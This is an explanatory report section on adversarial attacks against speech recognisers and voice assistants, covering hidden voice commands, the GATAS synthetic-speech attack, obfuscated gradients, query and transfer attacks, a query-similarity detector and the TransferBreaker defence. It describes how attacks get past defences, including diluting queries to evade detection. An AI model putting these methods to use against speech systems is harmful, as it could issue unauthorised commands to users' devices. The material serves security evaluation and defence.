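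Signal processing can also make a recogniser output chosen words if the audio doesn't have to sound normal. Spectrograms omit phase, so very different waveforms can have nearly the same features. For example, playing a 25-millisecond slice backwards changes the waveform but not the energy at each frequency. An attacker can therefore distort a spoken command until people hear only noise, while keeping the features that the recogniser uses. Zheng and colleagues describe two attacks that hide commands in noise-like sound, Hidden Voice Commands from 2016 and a 2019 attack by Abdullah and others. These sounds aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody would mistake them for an ordinary recording.

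The untargeted attack was attractive for CAPTCHAs because it transfers between recognisers, and a website can't know which one a bot will use. Abdullah and colleagues tried three promising attacks, and only the one that removes weak frequencies transferred well enough. However, a bot could defeat it by adding noise to the audio before transcribing it, so they designed a new version that adds noise itself and clips the strongest frequencies. They estimated a bot's chance of transcribing one of these CAPTCHAs at about one in 25,000, and people understood them better than Google's audio CAPTCHAs.

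### Searching through synthetic speech

In July 2026, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues described GATAS, which searches for ways of speaking a sentence instead of adding noise to a recording. It uses a text-to-speech model that represents each speech sound in a sentence as 512 numbers. Searching all of them would be slow, so GATAS draws one set of random values with similar statistics and mixes it into the original representation:

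new representation = (1 − κ) × original + κ × random

Each speech sound has its own κ between 0 and 1, so a sentence with 30 speech sounds requires a search over 30 numbers instead of 15,360. The text-to-speech model turns the result into audio, which usually sounds like natural speech because the model rarely produces anything else.

An evolutionary search looks for values of κ that change important words in the transcript while keeping the sound close to the original synthetic speech. As in Khare and colleagues' attack, the search scores these two goals separately. It stops early if at least half of the important words have changed and an automatic measure of sound quality is high enough.

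Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS with 100 sentences on the smallest Whisper model. They also ran the same evolutionary search on waveforms, by mixing the audio with random noise, and a PGD attack that used Whisper's gradients. Ten people rated some of the results from 1 to 5 for technical sound quality and for how coherent the speech was:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Changed transcripts | Characters changed | Sound quality | Coherence |
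|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | No | 98% | 4.7% | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| Same search on waveforms | No | 99% | 69.5% | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| PGD on waveforms | Yes | 100% | 15.7% | 3.73 | 3.98 |
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | – | – | 4.92 | 4.01 |

The 98% success rate counts any change in the transcript, so it doesn't measure how serious the errors were. An average change of 4.7% is only about two characters in a 40-character sentence. Some errors were larger, such as when Whisper transcribed "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". The other attacks changed more of the text and had slightly higher success rates.

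Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that representation matters more than access to the model's internals. Their results do show that it matters a lot when the attacker has no gradients. With the same search method, replacing the waveform with the text-to-speech representation raised the sound quality rating from 1.24 to 4.81.

Gradients also made a large difference. Among the attacks on waveforms, PGD had a sound quality rating of 3.73, compared with 1.24 for the search without gradients. Its coherence rating was slightly higher than that of GATAS, and it averaged 16 seconds per example, while GATAS averaged 222. The experiment didn't include an attack that uses gradients to change the text-to-speech representation, so the results can't show which of the two factors matters more.

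The comparison with PGD is also uneven. PGD changed about three times as much of the text as GATAS and used settings from an earlier paper. With a smaller perturbation, it might have sounded better and still changed as much text as GATAS. Mixing a recording with random noise is also a crude way to search waveforms. The perturbations in Occam's untargeted examples were much quieter than the speech, although Zheng and colleagues tested them on different recognisers.

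Changing a representation of speech doesn't guarantee natural sound. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also tested SMACK, an older attack that alters features such as rhythm and intonation, and its sound quality rating was only 1.31. Adapting it from targeted to untargeted attacks may have weakened it. The text-to-speech model in GATAS seems to work well because it can change individual speech sounds while keeping the rest of the voice natural.

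It is also unclear how many of the changed transcripts were mistakes. GATAS can alter how a word sounds, so Whisper may sometimes have transcribed the altered audio correctly. The listeners rated how coherent the speech was but didn't transcribe it, so they could still have given a sentence a good rating if "pound" had come to sound like "town". Alzantot and colleagues' listeners, by contrast, had to say which word they heard.

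## Does hiding the gradient make an audio model secure?

Hiding the gradient makes an audio model harder to attack but doesn't remove its weak points. A model is robust at a given ε only if no perturbation within that limit changes its output. An attack tests only some of these perturbations, so it may fail on a model that isn't robust. FGSM tests only one perturbation per recording, so its failure is very weak evidence of robustness.

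### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers have often concluded that a model was robust when the attack had only searched badly for adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design leaves an attacker with a missing, random or useless gradient even when the weights are open. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions set by the defences' developers.

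Rounding the input can remove the gradient without removing the weakness. The toy network described earlier has a loss of 1.1 and a gradient of (3, 1) at the input (0.3, 0.2). Suppose a new first step rounds each sample to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input now has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original recording. But raising both samples by 0.1 still increases the loss to 1.5, as it would without rounding.

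An attacker who has the weights can recover the gradient's direction by running the network with rounding, then computing the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. Carlini and Wagner had handled MP3 compression the same way. Athalye and colleagues extended the method to other steps that block the gradient, using a smooth approximation of each step to compute it. One defence they attacked turned each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. Its accuracy was 50% under its developers' iterative attack and 0% under theirs, with both attacks limited to ε = 0.031 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

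Another defence switched off random parts of the network on each run, and its developers tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. A gradient from one run reflects only the parts active in that run, and the next run uses a different selection. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step of an iterative attack and also fixed a numerical fault, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

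Similarly, a speech service that returns only text gives outsiders no usable gradient, although the company's engineers can compute one from the model's loss. Keeping that gradient secret doesn't remove any of the adversarial examples the engineers could find with it.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing because of a bad gradient:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
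- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Some inputs survive even when the perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger ε doesn't increase the success rate.

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must be missing adversarial examples that exist. The first sign of this kind of failure was that FGSM did more damage to Żelasko and colleagues' standard Transformer than seven steps of PGD did. Anyone who had tested the model with PGD alone would have thought it fairly robust.

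The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case. A defence can also combine real robustness with obfuscation. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that this is happening when a model resists white-box attacks very well but black-box attacks only fairly well.

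### What a sound test includes

A reliable security test starts by stating what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues accept that the weights may be secret, but argue that the test should at least assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a defence that makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust.

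The white-box part of the test needs iterative attacks that run until they stop improving. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Evaluators then use transfer and query-based attacks to check whether the gradient was misleading. The most demanding part is an adaptive attack, which they design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Averaging over random runs is one example.

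An evaluation that uses several attacks should also count a recording as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the recordings and another fools it on the other half. Each result alone suggests that the model is right half the time under attack, but an attacker who tries both attacks fools it on every recording.

This is harder for speech because the ranking of attacks changes with the recogniser. Olivier and Raj found that recognisers with a separate decoder resisted PGD better than those with only an encoder. They suspect the extra depth obfuscates the gradient, since the Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded every time on the Transformer version.

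Tests using gradient-free attacks can also give a misleading picture of a model's security. Olivier and Raj ran an untargeted version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm on seven full-size recognisers, and it added only 8 to 20 percentage points to the word error rate at an SNR of 20 dB. They also tried removing weak frequencies, which had caused errors in up to 100% of cases in Abdullah and colleagues' tests, but found little effect at SNRs above 20 dB. Olivier and Raj think the earlier recordings may have been of lower quality and so easier to disrupt.

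Ready-made tests for image classifiers only partly apply to speech recognition. *TransferBreaker* could use only two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard collection, because the other two need a ranking of classes or a clear decision boundary. A recogniser that outputs sentences has neither in a usable form.

### Comparing the attacks

The next table compares the main attacks in this report. It also includes SGEA, a 2021 attack that estimates the gradient for selected audio samples. Where published counts differ, the table gives the range.

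| Attack | Access needed | Queries per example | Reported success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Weights | None (up to 5,000 gradient steps) | 100% | DeepSpeech returns the exact sentence |
| Taori and colleagues | Full output probabilities | 150,000–300,000 | 35% | DeepSpeech returns the exact two-word phrase |
| SGEA | Full output probabilities | 78,000–300,000 | 98–100% | DeepSpeech returns the chosen phrase |
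| FakeBob | Similarity scores | About 5,000 | 99% | System accepts the voice as the chosen speaker |
| Devil's Whisper | Confidence scores | 150–1,500 | 50–100% | Commercial service returns the command |
| Occam | Final text | 10,000–30,000 | 100% | Commercial service still returns the command the attack started from |
| PhantomSound | Final text | About 1,500 | 68% | Commercial service returns a chosen command, usually one word different |
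| Removing weak frequencies | Final text | Under 15 | Up to 100% | Any error |
| NI-Occam | None | 0 | 52% | Voice assistant recognises the command from a loudspeaker |
| ZQ-Attack | None | 0 | 100% | At least one version of each command works |

The ranges come mostly from three overviews of earlier attacks. For SGEA, Zheng and colleagues list about 300,000 queries, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (ZQ-Attack) lists 100,000, and *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists 78,000. Some of the differences have simple explanations. Zheng and colleagues list about 30,000 queries for their own attack, Occam, on speech recognition and 10,000 on speaker recognition, and they allowed only 10,000 on Google's speech service. The ZQ-Attack paper lists 10,000 for Occam without these distinctions.

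The success rate of about 50% for Devil's Whisper comes from Zheng and colleagues' attempt to reproduce it on five services. Three of those didn't return confidence scores, so the researchers left out the part of the attack that uses them. The rate is therefore lower partly because the attack didn't have the access it was designed for.

Even if the query counts were agreed, the attacks couldn't be ranked by success rate, because changing any word in a transcript is much easier than producing a chosen sentence. Occam's success rate also can't fall below 100%, because it starts with audio that already works as an attack. The query counts are hard to compare too, since some are limits set in advance and others are averages that may leave out failed attacks.

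The reported success rate also depends on what researchers count as one attempt. Suppose each altered recording of a command has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. If the attacker makes ten recordings, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The attack's success rate is then 20% per recording but 89% per command.

### Withholding scores, limiting queries and detecting attacks

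Withholding scores is the easiest of these measures. It stops FakeBob, SGEA and the attack by Taori and colleagues from working directly on the service, because all three need scores that change gradually with the audio. Zheng and colleagues argue that legitimate users may not need the scores. A transcription program, however, could use them to mark doubtful words.

Decision-only and transfer attacks work without the model's scores, but they usually perform worse. On speaker recognition, FakeBob, which uses scores, needed about 5,000 queries and produced perturbations with an SNR of about 31 dB. Occam, which sees only the model's decisions, needed about 10,000 queries and reached an SNR of only 14 dB. The two attacks had different targets, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much harder an attack is without scores.

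Limiting queries mainly affects attacks that need many of them. If a service allows 1,000 queries per account per day, an attack that needs 30,000 takes a month with one account or a day with 30. PhantomSound needs 1,500 queries, which take two days with one account. Removing weak frequencies takes fewer than 15, which no practical limit would stop, and transfer attacks such as ZQ-Attack aren't affected. An attacker can also reuse a finished recording, without repeating the queries used to make it, until the service changes its model.

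An operator can instead look for runs of similar queries, since most query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of one recording. Guo and colleagues built a detector that stores the last 75 recordings and fingerprints each one by the peaks in its spectrogram, a technique also used to identify songs. It compares each new recording with the stored ones and raises an alarm if the average similarity is too high. They set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary clips would trigger an alarm.

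The detection rates were 98% for CommanderSong, 85% for Devil's Whisper, 84% for an attack that hides its perturbation behind louder sounds, and 82.5% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Adding a little noise to the audio before fingerprinting raised the average to about 94%. Each rate is the share of 75-query blocks that triggered an alarm, so it understates the chance of catching a long attack at least once. For example, the attack that hides its perturbation sent about 5,000 queries and set off 56 alarms.

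Attackers can evade the detector by mixing in unrelated recordings. When these made up half of all queries, the detection rate for Devil's Whisper fell from 85% to 33%, although the rate for the Carlini and Wagner attack hardly changed. At 60%, the rates for all four attacks were about 5% or lower. Guo and colleagues argue that the extra queries would make an attack far more expensive, but at 60% the attacker sends only 2.5 times as many. That probably wouldn't deter someone who needs 1,500 queries, though it might deter someone who needs 30,000.

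The test also provides little evidence about the attacks a commercial service would face. Three of the four attacks compute gradients on an open model, so a real attacker would run them on a private copy and the service would never receive the queries. Only the fourth, Devil's Whisper, queries commercial services. Guo and colleagues didn't test Occam or other attacks that lack public code. Their detector also has nothing to detect when an attacker makes the examples on substitute models.

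### TransferBreaker

Stopping transfer requires changing the model. *TransferBreaker*, published in October 2026, does this for companies that fine-tune a public recogniser and keep the result private. Such private models remain vulnerable to untargeted adversarial examples made using the public model.

The usual defence, adversarial training, makes new adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it to transcribe them correctly. TransferBreaker trains on the examples that an outsider is most likely to use. At each training step, it randomly chooses whether to make them with only the public model's gradient or to start with that gradient and gradually mix in the private model's, to find perturbations that work on both models.

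TransferBreaker also compares the two models' internal representations of the audio. It penalises the private model if its representation of an altered recording is far from the public model's representation of the original. The total training loss is

L(original audio) + 4 × L(altered audio) + 2.5 × D

where L is the usual recognition loss and D is the mean squared distance between the two representations.

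Averaged over four recognisers and three languages, the word error rate under transferred attacks fell from 92.6% to 27.8%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 42.8%. However, errors on unaltered speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. Training took about 12 times as long as plain fine-tuning and 1.8 times as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the finished model runs no slower.

The adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence. The attacker applies TransferBreaker to the public model, using a different collection of speech, and makes adversarial examples on the resulting substitute. These are the average word error rates for the three recognisers and two languages in that test:

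| How the private model was trained | Unaltered speech | Attack from the public model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Examples from the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The simpler method in the third row looks slightly better than full TransferBreaker if the adaptive test is left out, but it does much worse in that test, where the attacker knows the defence. Full TransferBreaker is only about two percentage points better than ordinary adversarial training in the adaptive test, so its main advantage is against attackers who use the public model unchanged.

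The attack is stronger when the substitute more closely matches the private model. When the substitute was trained on the same data and differed only in its random seed, the word error rate was 45–53%, depending on the recogniser and language. With the private model's own gradient, it was 54.5–61.0%. Hiding the weights still gives some protection, but an attacker who can copy the training process can achieve most of the effect of a white-box attack.

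The experiments cover only untargeted attacks on digital audio files, mostly at an SNR of 27 dB. Untargeted attacks can still cause serious errors that are hard to notice. In one example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a fluent subtitle credit thanking viewers for watching.

### Commercial systems and playback through the air

Many attacks that work on audio files fail when a loudspeaker plays the audio to a voice assistant. In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues tested ten examples of each attack on three online speech services and five assistants. All ten Devil's Whisper examples worked on Google's and Microsoft's services and two worked on Amazon's, but none worked on an assistant. Examples made on DeepSpeech with an attack like Carlini and Wagner's failed on every service and assistant.

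Google's and Microsoft's online services hide their gradients just as their assistants do, so hidden gradients can't explain the difference. Sound loses energy as it travels through the air, and walls and furniture add echoes that can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Wang and colleagues played the same music with the plain spoken command mixed in at the same power, and the devices recognised the command every time, so the music wasn't drowning it out. They suspect that the assistants' processing removes the perturbation before recognition.

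A louder perturbation creates another problem, because assistants tend to ignore noisy commands. When Wang and colleagues played genuine wake-up phrases with added white noise, every device responded reliably at SNRs of 15 dB or more. At 5 dB, Google's assistant responded 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never. The FakeBob examples in the survey had an SNR of about 0 dB when played aloud, so the assistants might have rejected them even if the voice had matched.

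SMACK, which changes the rhythm and intonation of speech instead of adding noise, did better. It succeeded eight times out of ten on Google's online service, four on Google Home and three on Siri. It can only make a system mistake words for similar-sounding ones, which limits what an attacker can make the assistant do. Bixby sometimes corrected these errors. After first transcribing "typhoon is coming" as "an iPhone is coming", it went back to the more sensible wording.

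A year later, ZQ-Attack did much better on Siri and Alexa without using the assistants' gradients or sending them any queries, but the loudspeaker was only about 10 centimetres away. Companies have updated their assistants since both tests, so the exact success rates are probably out of date.
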